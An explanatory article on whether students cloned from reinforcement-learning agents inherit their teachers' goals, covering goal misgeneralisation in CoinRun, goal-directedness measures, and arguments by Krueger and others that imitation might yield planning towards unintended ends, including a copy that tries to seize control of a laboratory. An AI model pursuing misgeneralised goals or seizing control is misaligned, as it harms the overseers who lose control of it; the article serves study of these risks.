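# Policy distillation from reinforcement-learning experts: do clones inherit their teachers' goal pursuit?

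## How is a policy copied from an agent trained by reinforcement learning?

Policy distillation trains one neural network, the student, to copy the policy of another, the teacher. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here, the teacher learned its policy by reinforcement learning, which means that it acted, received a number called a reward at each step, and changed until it collected more reward. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) list compressing large networks, speeding up learning and training multi-task agents among the uses of distillation. The best-known multi-task example is Gato, a single network that copied hundreds of specialist agents.

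### Reinforcement learning in a small game

In a simple game, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five board, and the exit is in the top right. On each turn the agent moves one square up, down, left or right. It loses one point per move, and the game ends when it reaches the exit.

The square that the agent occupies is the situation, which the technical literature usually calls the "state". The move is the action, and the −1 that follows it is the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over one whole game, or episode. The shortest routes take eight moves, so the best possible return is −8, while an agent that takes twenty moves to reach the exit gets −20. Many textbooks also shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step, but that isn't necessary for this game.

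The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. At first it might give each of the four directions a probability of 0.25 on every square. Nobody tells the agent where the exit is or which moves are sensible. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent improves by alternating between two steps. The first estimates the return the agent can expect from each situation onwards if it keeps its current policy. The second shifts the policy towards the actions with better expected returns. Squares beside the exit soon have the best estimates, because one good move from there ends the game. The estimates then rise for the squares that lead to them, and so on back to the starting corner. In larger problems, the estimates come from the agent's own play, and a neural network replaces the table of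 squares.

The reward plays no part after training stops. The trained policy is a function that takes a square and returns four action probabilities. Training with the reward lowered the probability of actions that led to poor returns, but the function does not necessarily contain any representation of the exit.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to copy such an agent is behaviour cloning. An engineer lets the trained agent play many games and records each situation along with the action the agent took. A new network then learns to predict the action from the situation, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a photograph. The method works the same way whoever produced the recordings. Gammelli and colleagues note that the expert in robotics is typically a human operator or an existing control policy.

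Suppose that the trained teacher has two favourite routes. In seven games out of ten it climbs the left edge of the board and then follows the top edge to the exit. In the other three it follows the bottom edge and then climbs the right edge. Both take eight moves. The student, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, learns from the recorded pairs by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

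Here $n$ is the number of recorded pairs, $s_i$ is the situation in the $i$-th pair, $a_i$ is the action the teacher took there, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the student gives to that action. Each pair's term, $-\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$, is zero when the student is certain of the teacher's action and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The term is 0.11 if the student gave the teacher's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. For actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a robot's joint, engineers often use the squared distance between the student's action and the teacher's instead.

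In the record, the teacher goes up from the starting corner 70 times out of 100 and right the other 30. If the student goes up with probability $p$ and right otherwise, its average loss there is $-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.7$. The student therefore minimizes the loss by matching the teacher's action statistics, meaning how often the teacher takes each action in the situations it visits.

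The formula contains no reward, neither the −1 per move nor the return of −8. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes this part of the definition of the problem. The learner sees trajectories without rewards, and its user hopes it will perform nearly as well as the expert on a reward function it never observes. The paper does not assume that the expert is good, and cloning a teacher that dawdles for twenty moves produces a slow clone.

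An engineer can still use reward to select or weight the examples before cloning begins. Gammelli and colleagues describe a procedure that ranks the recorded episodes by return and clones only the top few per cent. A finer-grained version multiplies each pair's loss by an estimate of how much better than average the action was. In both cases, the student is still trained to predict the action.

### Copying the teacher's full probabilities

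One recorded move is thin evidence about a policy. It shows that the teacher went up this time, and leaves open whether it would have gone up always or only slightly more often than not. If the engineer has the teacher network itself and not just its recorded games, the student can learn from all the probabilities at once. Policy distillation is the wider family that includes this option, and Weltevrede and colleagues treat behaviour cloning as the special case in which the student has only situation-action pairs, with no access to the teacher's probabilities, its estimates of future return or the rewards. (Other members of the family do supply some of these.)

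To match one set of probabilities to another, researchers need a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a teacher $\pi_T$ and a student $\pi_S$ in situation $s$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) = \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_S(a \mid s)}.$$

The divergence between teacher and student is the sum, over all actions, of the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, weighted by the teacher's probability. In the starting corner, the teacher goes up with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. A student that has learned only that the teacher takes one of these two actions gives each a probability of 0.5, so the divergence is $0.7 \ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 \ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.236 - 0.153$, or about 0.08. The divergence is zero only when the student's probabilities match the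 teacher's.

The measure is not symmetric, so swapping teacher and student gives a different number. Researchers use both versions, and Weltevrede and colleagues' loss runs from student to teacher. The two versions differ little for the undecided student and a lot for one that has nearly stopped taking the teacher's second route.

| Student's probabilities (up / right) | KL, teacher to student | KL, student to teacher |
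|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The teacher-to-student version heavily penalizes a student for almost never taking an action that the teacher takes fairly often. The reverse version penalizes this less, but gives a larger penalty for taking actions that the teacher avoids.

If the teacher draws its moves from its own probabilities, behaviour cloning and the teacher-to-student version pull the student towards the same policy in the recorded situations, but training on the full probabilities takes fewer examples. For instance, with a long enough record, the undecided student in the corner has an average cloning loss of 0.69. The lowest loss any student can reach there is 0.61, because the teacher's own choice is partly random. The difference, 0.08, is the KL divergence.

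*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method under that name, using deep Q-networks as teachers. These networks play Atari video games by predicting the future return of every available action and taking the action with the highest prediction. A record of the actions taken leaves out the alternatives, even those with almost equal predictions. Rusu and colleagues therefore stored all the predictions with each screen image, converted them into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher probabilities to higher values, and trained a new network to match those probabilities.

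That conversion keeps the teacher's ranking of the actions and the differences between their values, but loses the distance to the exit. On a square of the board three moves from the exit, a move towards it has a predicted return of −3 and a move away from it −5. On a square seven moves out, the figures are −7 and −9. The softmax depends only on the differences between values, so the student gets the same target for this pair of moves on both squares, about 0.88 against 0.12. In one variant, Rusu and colleagues had the student reproduce the raw predictions, which preserves the distance.

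### Inside and outside the teacher's record

The teacher's two routes run along the edges of the board and cover sixteen squares. The nine squares in the middle never appear in the record. For a clone of this teacher, the edge squares are therefore on-distribution and the middle squares are off-distribution. The cloning loss has no term for the middle squares, so whatever the student does there is a by-product of what it learned on the edges. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses control theory to make the general point that a good fit to the expert's data guarantees a match only near the expert's own trajectories.

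If a clone departs from its teacher's choice once in a hundred moves, one of those errors can put it in a situation that no recorded game contains. It has no example to follow there, so its next move is more likely to be wrong too, and each new error can take it further from the teacher's route.

The reward a clone loses through its errors depends on whether it can recover from them. Suppose an episode has 100 steps worth one point each, and the clone departs from its teacher in one step out of a thousand, measured in the teacher's own situations. The chance that an episode contains a departure is then at most one in ten. If a single departure can forfeit everything, the clone may lose up to ten points per episode on average; if each error affected only its own step, it would lose a tenth of a point. Doubling the length of the episode quadruples the worst-case loss. Foster and colleagues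 show that this classical bound is too pessimistic for cloning with the logarithmic loss above. If the total reward of an episode stays within a fixed range and the family of candidate policies is not too complex, the number of recorded episodes a clone needs does not grow with their length. They also ran experiments with experts trained by reinforcement learning, one to walk in a physics simulator and one to play the Atari game *BeamRider*. The clones' shortfall in reward did not grow as the episodes got longer.

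This guarantee covers a clone in the same environment as its teacher. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) considers environments whose dynamics change after training, and proposes letting the clone abstain as a safeguard. In robotics, clones often face situations missing from their training data even without such a change. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that expert demonstrations rarely include the unexpected failures and recoveries that a robot meets in use.

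Unlike cloning, distillation can get around the gap because the engineer has the teacher network and can use it to compute target probabilities for any situation, including the nine middle squares. Rusu and colleagues still took all their training situations from the teacher's play, but other methods take them from the student's own play.

### Outcomes and resemblance

Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the limits of copying with a robot that has to cross a city as fast as possible and can learn from an expert's routes. With behaviour cloning, the robot learns to turn right at a particular junction, and it can fail at junctions the expert never visited. With inverse reinforcement learning, the alternative they describe, the robot tries to infer from the routes what the expert wanted, perhaps faster roads and fewer stop signs, and then finds new routes with those features.

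Reinforcement learning selects the teacher's behaviour for its outcomes, but policy distillation selects the student's behaviour for its resemblance to the teacher's. An agent pursues a goal when it chooses actions because they lead to an outcome, and changes them when the route to that outcome changes. In the recorded situations, a perfect copy gets the same outcomes as the teacher, so its return there cannot show whether it pursues those outcomes or has learned only the statistics of the teacher's actions.

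The teacher may not pursue a goal either. If a wall blocks the left edge of the board, an agent trained only on the open board may keep pushing upwards against it, even though it was once rewarded for reaching the exit. A record of good play also does not establish what the goal was. Gammelli and colleagues point out that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, including, trivially, a reward of zero everywhere.

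## What would show that a clone pursues its teacher's goal?

Policies with quite different aims can fit the same record without a single error. A corridor of seven cells is enough to show how.

### Three clones in a corridor

The cells are numbered 1 to 7. The agent starts in cell 4, and in training the coin always lies in cell 7. Taking the coin earns a reward of 1, and an episode ends when the agent takes it or has made six moves. A situation is a pair of numbers, the agent's cell and the coin's cell. The trained teacher moves right three times, so its record contains one action and three situations, with the agent in cell 4, 5 or 6 and the coin in cell 7.

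Suppose we train three clones on this record. The right-mover always goes right. The coin-seeker steps towards the coin, wherever it lies. The lookup table stores the three recorded situations with their actions, and in any other situation it goes left or right with equal probability. All three assign probability 1 to the teacher's action in every recorded situation, so their cloning loss and their KL divergence from the teacher are both zero. A longer record from the same corridor would only repeat these three situations.

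With the coin in cell 1, the right-mover walks to cell 7, pushes against the end wall for its last three moves, and gets 0. The coin-seeker walks left and gets 1. The lookup table has no entries for this coin position, so it moves left or right at random. It can first reach the coin only on the third or fifth move, because an even number of moves can't cover an odd distance. One of the eight possible three-move sequences is left, left, left, a probability of 8/64. Three of the 32 five-move sequences first reach the coin on the last move, which adds 6/64. The lookup table therefore succeeds with probability 14/64, about 22%, so one collected coin is weak evidence that a clone seeks coins. Five in a row would be much stronger evidence, since the lookup table would do that only about once in 2,000 attempts.

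### When the teacher has learned the wrong goal

The coin-seeking clone inherited its teacher's goal only if the teacher sought the coin too. We can't tell this from the teacher's reward in training, because the reward would have been the same if the teacher had just learned to go right.

Reinforcement learning does produce such teachers. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

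This is goal misgeneralisation: a capable agent pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its designers intended. The reward was correct, since agents were rewarded only for getting the coin. But going right earned the same reward in every training level, and the agents learned to go right instead, perhaps because that is easier to learn. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in it.

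The share of coins collected can be misleading, because an agent that only moves right will often run into the coin. If the coin in the corridor lands at random in any cell except the starting one, the right-mover still collects it half the time, because cells 5, 6 and 7 are on its way. The same thing happens in the real game. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on curing the problem, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that this difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. For their own comparison, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see.

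So the reward alone is the wrong yardstick for a clone. In the corridor with the coin in cell 1, the outcomes are these:

| Policy | Takes the coin in cell 1 | Reaches cell 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-mover | never | always |
| Coin-seeker | always | never |
| Lookup table | 22% | 22% |

If the teacher simply moves right, a clone that never takes the coin has copied it faithfully, and a clone that always takes the coin has acquired a goal the teacher did not have. Counting only reward would get both cases backwards. An evaluation therefore has to test the teacher and the clone in the same off-distribution situations and compare their behaviour with each other as well as with the reward.

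### Tests outside the record

The simplest test is to move the goal. A clone that goes to the coin wherever it lies must be responding to the coin and not only to a direction. Passing still doesn't show much flexibility, since a clone that only follows the rule "reduce the distance to the coin" would pass in an open corridor but get stuck behind the first wall. Failing is also ambiguous, because a clone might leave the coin in cell 1 only because it never learned to go left. The corridor record contains no left moves, and cloning lowers the probability of actions that never occur.

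It also isn't always clear which goal to move. In CoinRun, the agents could have been heading for the end wall rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues checked this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward to guide training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A student trained on the agent's actions might therefore learn a different goal than one trained on the critic's estimates.

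Another test blocks the usual route. On the five-by-five board, the wall should stand halfway up the left edge, where the record contains only upward moves and the way round leads through unrecorded middle squares. A wall directly above the starting corner would be a weaker test, because the teacher leaves that corner upwards in 70% of games and to the right in 30%. A clone that has only the teacher's action statistics would bump into the wall two or three times on average, then go right and follow the bottom edge to the exit. A clone that reaches the exit from the left-edge wall clearly more often than a random walk would has changed its route to reach the same outcome. A clone that keeps pushing at that wall may have no goal, or it may have one and not know how to cross the middle.

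A test can change the dynamics, meaning what the actions do, by leaving the coin in cell 7 and swapping the two controls so that "right" moves the agent left. Even the coin-seeker fails this test. It has no memory, so it presses "right" in every cell and ends up against the wall at cell 1. A clone with memory could notice its mistake after one press, when it would be in cell 3, four steps from the coin with five moves left. After two wrong presses it would be five steps away with four moves left, and could not reach the coin in time even if it was pursuing it. Whether a clone passes therefore depends on its memory and the length of the episode as well as its goal.

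The last kind of test changes the environment so that a trained habit no longer leads to the rewarded outcome. In a maze game with keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless. This is good evidence that the agents weren't pursuing opened chests, but they could have had either a habit of picking up keys or a goal of collecting them. Lengthening or blocking the route to a spare key would help to distinguish the two.

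A conflict can also have no correct answer. In another of their mazes, agents that had learned to go to a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of the cases that counted. Training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape, so a clone that preferred the red line would differ from its teacher without being any less goal-directed.

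### Lack of skill or lack of a goal

A clone can fail any of these tests because it lacks skill. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralisation, where a policy acts incompetently in new situations, from goal misgeneralisation, where it competently advances the wrong goal. The paper adds that the usual remedies can affect the two differently. If an agent plans with a learned model of its world, improving that model might fix incompetence, but could help the agent pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

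Researchers can therefore investigate why a clone leaves the coin in cell 1 by training it to move left in a task without coins, then repeating the test. If it now fetches the coin, it probably lacked the skill before. If it still runs to cell 7, a wrong goal or a fixed habit is more likely. The choice of training task matters, because one that always ends at the left wall could simply teach the clone a new habit.

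Langosco and colleagues also adapt a statistical method from earlier work on telling agents from devices. It compares how probable a run is if it comes from an agent heading for some square with how probable it is if it comes from a device that merely reacts to whatever is in front of it. On a 20-by-20 grid, the method gave runs that went efficiently to the place where the goal used to be a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. It gave 0.0674 to runs that moved at random until they crossed a memorised path and then followed it, which is close to what a lookup-table clone would do. Langosco and colleagues scripted the runs themselves, so they were checking their definition and not measuring any trained network. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

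### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. For a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome, MEG measures how much better we can predict a policy by assuming that it optimises $U$ than by assuming that it acts at random.

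The supposition has to yield definite probabilities. For every level of expected utility that some policy could attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that attains it. These maximum-entropy policies run from complete incompetence to perfect play, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. In a setting with a series of moves, the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\mathrm{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi^{\mathrm{maxent}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right],$$

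where $|A|$ is the number of available actions and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over what happens when the policy $\pi$ itself is acting. In their simplest example a mouse steps towards a piece of cheese or away from it. A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time scores 0.19, a perfect mouse scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

For the corridor, let $U$ be 1 if the agent gets the coin within six moves and 0 otherwise, and let moves after the coin have no effect. Of the 64 possible sequences of six moves, 14 collect the coin, which gives the lookup table's 14/64. The best predictor is the policy that picks evenly among those 14. It goes right with probability 12/14 on the first move, 10/12 on the second and 8/10 on the third. The product is 8/14, compared with 1/8 for random play, so the score is $\ln(64/14)$, about 1.52. The score could reach $6 \ln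 2$, or 4.16, for a policy that was the only optimal one over six moves. Going straight to the coin is weaker evidence of a goal than that, because the agent could take one step left and still get the coin in time.

MEG doesn't distinguish the three clones on training situations alone. All three score exactly 1.52, because the score averages over the situations each policy reaches by its own actions, and in the training corridor the clones reach the same situations and take the same actions. Changing the utility function to reward reaching cell 7 also gives all three 1.52, as does every other comparison in which they behave alike.

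With the coin in cell 1 it can:

| Clone | Towards the coin, coin in cell 7 | Towards the coin, coin in cell 1 | Towards cell 7, coin in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-mover | 1.52 | 0.25, by avoiding it | 1.52 |
| Coin-seeker | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0.25, by avoiding it |
| Lookup table | 1.52 | 0 | 0 |

The two values of 0.25 arise because MEG also counts systematically avoiding an outcome as goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative sign. They acknowledge that MEG covers only behaviour on distribution. They suggest running it on deliberately altered environments, as in the last two columns, but leave this to future work.

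The measure also needs access to the environment, so a file of recorded moves isn't enough. Errors lower the score. In a small grid with a cliff, the score towards the environment's reward fell from 2.4 to 0.5 as the share of random moves in the policy rose from 10% to 40%. A clone that scores below its teacher may therefore have the same goal but make more errors. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently in the starting situation and so spend their time in different places. A single copying error at the start could cause this. Finally, the researcher chooses which outcome to test, and any policy without randomness looks fully goal-directed towards its own actions. The right-mover would therefore look fully goal-directed towards moving right.

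### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy once its actions began to have different effects. This criterion doesn't rest on prediction. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. The right-mover in its training corridor is much like the rock.

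Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on ice between two squares, one of which holds cheese. The mouse reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, these figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left passes the test. The test requires that the mouse learn of the change, which Kenton and colleagues suppose it can do over repeated trials.

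A trained network with frozen parameters usually has no such opportunity. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is not, in general, an agent by their definition, but that the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. They say the same of a thermostat, which won't adjust if the heater starts to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently for such a heater.

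A frozen clone generally fails this criterion, but so does its frozen teacher, so the failure doesn't show that copying lost something. The whole process of training the teacher, recording it and cloning it does adapt, because swapping the controls before the teacher trains leads to a different record and a different clone. The cloning step alone doesn't adapt. With the record fixed, the loss doesn't depend on how the corridor now works, so the clone comes out the same whatever the actions now do. A clone with memory is a harder case because it might adjust within an episode, which could be tested by swapping the controls.

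MacDermott and colleagues object that the verdict from Kenton and colleagues' criterion can depend on how one draws the causal model. The criterion requires the modeller to mark some variables as mechanisms, which govern how the others behave, and the same mouse counts as an agent in a model with such variables but not in one without them. MacDermott and colleagues also prefer a graded answer to a yes or no. But their own measure can't distinguish a lookup table from a policy that seeks the coin until someone moves the coin, and Kenton and colleagues' criterion at least specifies what to change.

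### The missing experiment

There may be no published experiment that clones a misgeneralising agent and then tests the clone. Langosco and colleagues tested only agents trained by reinforcement learning. So did Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They repeated a maze experiment in which agents learn to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese always lay in training, instead of to the cheese. They also showed sample runs to the language model GPT-4 Turbo, and in 80% of queries it pointed out that the runs could not show whether the goal was the cheese or its location. An experimenter can therefore use a language model to list the goals that fit a record before choosing a test.

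The experiment looks easy to run, but cloning one misgeneralising CoinRun agent would not be enough. If the clone also ran past the coin, it might have inherited that behaviour from the teacher. But it might also have learned to go right for the same reason the teacher did, because going right is easier to learn than getting the coin, and it would then have done so whatever the teacher's goal was.

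Comparing clones of two teachers with different goals would answer this question. Researchers could train one agent with the coin always at the end of the level, and another with coins spread over the last fifth. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that the second kind of training is enough to make an agent seek coins anywhere. The researchers would then record both agents only in levels with the coin at the end, train a clone on each set of recordings, and test the clones with the coin moved. If both clones run past it equally often, their behaviour in new levels comes from the students and the levels, not from the teachers' goals. If the coin-seeking teacher's clone stops for the coin more often, the recordings must have carried some information about the goal.

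No such trace could exist in the seven-cell corridor, because a right-moving teacher and a coin-seeking teacher leave identical records there. Their records might differ in CoinRun, because the coin-seeker could slow down or jump differently as the coin comes into view.

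## Why might imitation pass on a goal, and why might it not?

Suppose someone ran the two-teacher experiment in CoinRun, and the clone of the coin-seeking agent stopped for the coin more often than the other clone did. An observer might report that the first clone acts as its teacher would, that it represents its teacher's goal, or that it wants the coin. One of these claims can be true when another is false, though people often treat them as the same.

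A clone matches its teacher in a given situation if it takes the same actions with the same probabilities. The lookup table from the corridor matches its teacher perfectly, but only in the recorded situations. A clone that matched its teacher in every possible situation would change its route wherever the teacher would, so if the teacher pursued the coin, the clone would too. Real clones fall somewhere between these two cases.

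A clone represents its teacher's goal if something inside its network tracks the outcome the teacher is heading for. It could do this without pursuing the goal itself, just as a chess commentator tracks what both players are trying to do without needing either to win. For example, a clone with memory might be trained to copy two CoinRun agents, one that seeks coins and one that runs to the end wall. To predict the next move, it would have to work out from earlier moves which agent it was copying, so it would need some internal record of the goal. But it might use that record only to choose between two sets of stored habits.

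Here, a clone pursues a goal if it finds new ways to reach the outcome when the usual ones fail. Pursuing the goal can make a clone less like its teacher. For example, a clone that takes a shortcut its teacher always overlooked is better at reaching the exit but imitates the teacher less accurately.

### The argument from prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a short argument in 2023 which Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate in order to reject. If an imitator can simulate people reasoning from ends to means, the ability to reason that way must exist somewhere inside it. For a clone and its teacher, the argument is roughly this:

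1. The teacher chooses its actions for what they lead to.
2. The clone predicts the teacher's actions correctly, in new situations as well as recorded ones.
3. The only way to get the new situations right is to do something like the teacher's reasoning.
4. Therefore the clone also reasons from outcomes to actions.

The third premise is false for mildly new situations. Suppose the teacher on the five-by-five board plans the shortest route, prefers going up when two routes tie, and meets boards with one wall between two neighbouring squares. The wall has 40 possible positions. A clone that goes up whenever it can, and otherwise right, makes the same moves as the teacher in 36 of them. It gets stuck only when the wall blocks a move to the right in the top row. This clone never considers where its moves lead, but its moves on those 36 boards can't distinguish it from a planner. With many walls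 and dead ends, the rule would often fail, and it is much harder to think of a method that would work without some kind of search.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that the clone predicts its teacher in new situations. It gives no reason to expect that a given clone will, and a clone that fails there may have no goal at all. The first premise can fail too, since a teacher trained by reinforcement learning may just repeat moves that earned reward before, as the CoinRun agents perhaps did. An accurate predictor of that teacher would need only the same habits.

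Even if the argument succeeds, one could object that the clone only borrows its teacher's goal. An assistant that keeps learning from one person might help in the garden while that person gardens, then switch to cooking when the person does. Its aim would be whatever the person was doing, not gardening itself. But a clone whose parameters are frozen after training would keep pursuing the old goal if its teacher later adopted a new one.

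### The argument from simplicity

The argument from prediction doesn't explain why a network would learn the teacher's reasoning when a list of its habits fits the record equally well. David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, offers a reason:

1. A flexible model that prefers simple explanations, trained to imitate decisions that came from planning, should learn a good approximation of the planning.
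2. It is unlikely to learn exactly the right version.
3. Therefore it might plan towards something that nobody intended, and could be dangerous.

Krueger uses human decisions as his main example, but adds that what matters is whether long-horizon planning is a good model of the process behind the decisions. That could also be true of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In replies to readers, he says the core of the argument is an intuition that a preference for simplicity favours something like a planning process over something like a lookup table.

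Whether it does depends on the record. On the original board, the teacher moves from only fifteen squares. Recording one of four directions for each square takes two bits, so the whole table takes 30 bits, about four characters of text. No planning program is that short. But if every game has a new layout of walls, with each of the 40 boundaries between squares either open or closed, there are about a trillion possible layouts. A list of 10,000 recorded moves then takes 20,000 bits, or 2,500 characters, while a program that finds the shortest route on any layout takes a few hundred characters, however long the record is. So the argument is weak for clones of agents that always played the same level, and much stronger for clones whose records cover many different levels.

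Simplicity for a neural network, though, depends on its architecture and training, not on length in characters. For the CoinRun agents, "go right" seems to have been simpler than "get the coin" across all their different levels. A preference for simplicity can therefore lead a network to learn a habit, or to plan towards the wrong outcome, even when the record is varied.

Krueger worries about the second case. In his example, a person plans over a limited number of steps, or has a utility function with an upper limit, and the model learns a version of the planning without that limit. The same could happen in a corridor. Suppose the teacher looks six moves ahead and stands still if it finds no coin within that distance. In the seven-cell corridor the coin is never more than six moves away, so the record can't show that the limit exists. If we then put both agents in a thirty-cell corridor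 with the coin twenty cells away, the teacher stands still and a clone without the limit walks to the coin. Imitation could therefore produce a clone that pursues the goal more consistently than its teacher, and so fails to act as its teacher would.

Krueger himself lists three counter-arguments. The person being imitated may know things the model can't see, in which case the model may arrive at a very different solution. Mistakes in the copy may be relatively harmless. Engineers could also restrict the kinds of model they train to rule out planning. He says he is very uncertain about how much the problem matters.

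A reader suggested another defence: training a second network to tell the copy from the original. If the imitated person never tries to seize control of the laboratory, a copy that did so would be easy to spot. Krueger replied that he doubts anyone will have such an idealised detector soon enough, and that he is concerned with the practical problem of systems people might build in the coming decades. The defence is more realistic for a small game agent, because an experimenter can run teacher and clone side by side in thousands of new levels, but it still works only for the kinds of level the experimenter thinks of generating.

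### The argument from the loss

The main argument against inheritance starts from the cloning loss:

1. Cloning changes the student only to make the teacher's recorded actions more probable.
2. No part of the loss depends on what those actions lead to.
3. Therefore nothing in the loss favours a new route to the teacher's goal that the teacher would not take.

In the recorded situations, the loss penalizes such a route. Suppose the five-by-five board has a hidden fifth button that the teacher never discovered. Pressing it on the square above the starting corner moves the agent to a square beside the exit. An agent that uses the button reaches the exit in three moves, for a return of −3 instead of −8, so reinforcement learning would make pressing it more probable as soon as the agent tried it. Cloning would make it less probable, because a student that presses the button half the time on that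 square has an average loss of 0.69 there, compared with zero for a student that always goes up as the teacher does. Making the student larger and giving it more data would bring it closer to the teacher's eight-move route, not the three-move one.

The loss has no effect outside the record, so the student's behaviour there depends on its architecture, its starting parameters and how it happened to fit the recorded situations. The arguments from prediction and simplicity are about these influences, so the argument from the loss doesn't refute either one. The corridor clones showed that a student can get a perfect score without pursuing a goal, but goal pursuit could still be a likely by-product of getting one.

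The reward is no better at controlling the teacher's behaviour in situations the teacher never met, as the CoinRun agents show. The two kinds of training differ partly because the teacher met a wider range of situations than its clone. Early in training, the teacher wandered all over the board, including the nine middle squares, and learned which moves there led towards the exit. By the time an engineer recorded its games, it used only the edges. So the teacher might be able to find its way back from the middle when its clone can't, although it might also have forgotten how.

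Krueger discusses a related argument that imitation is safe because supervised learning adjusts a model to do well on its current input and has no built-in incentive to influence the world. He thinks this intuition has some validity but could create false confidence, because depending on the task and the training details, the model might still behave as if it sought to influence the world. A student can copy behaviour shaped by the incentives in its teacher's reward without having had such incentives itself during training.

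### Copying compared with reinforcing one's own attempts

A comment on Gwern Branwen's post *Decision Transformer Tool AIs Are Secret Agent AIs* offers an intermediate view. A decision transformer learns to predict actions from records that include the return, so a user can ask it for actions that lead to a high return. According to the comment, a model trained by maximum likelihood on existing data (which is what minimising the cloning loss amounts to) is less goal-directed than one trained by repeatedly reinforcing its own samples. It is still somewhat goal-directed, because it has to simulate a goal-directed agent to predict one well. But maximum likelihood mostly trains the model to cover all the possibilities, so it doesn't emphasise reasoning. Repeated reinforcement improves quality but reduces variety.

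Suppose a teacher takes a northern route in half its games and a southern route in the other half. The northern route succeeds 90% of the time and the southern one 60%. A clone that copies the even split succeeds in 75% of games. If the clone then plays its own games and trains only on the successful ones, it takes the northern route 60% of the time after one round, because that route makes up 45 of every 75 successes. It takes the northern route 69% of the time after two rounds and 98% after ten, when it succeeds in about 89% of games.

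The comment is an informal judgement not backed by an experiment, and its first half depends on the argument from prediction. Its second half accurately describes how each kind of training changes the probabilities. But a student that always takes the northern route may reach the outcome more reliably and still be acting from habit. If goal-directedness is judged by whether the student changes route when its usual one closes, ten rounds of reinforcement on the same two routes might have made it no more goal-directed, and might even have removed the only alternative it knew.

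In policy distillation, the teacher has already been through such rounds. Its record shows the 98% split, and the clone copies the result of that selection. The comparison in the comment therefore applies less well to a clone of a reinforcement-learning agent than to a model trained on text that people happened to write. But the clone never tests its own attempts, so nothing corrects an error that the teacher would have learned to avoid.

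A record with no column for rewards may still contain signs of them. Another comment under the same post notes that rewards can appear in less crude forms than an explicit number of points. A clone that sees a game's screen, for example, may see the score. It could learn to associate certain actions with a rising score, although the cloning loss would favor this only where it helped predict the teacher's actions.

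### Cohen and Hutter's case for safety

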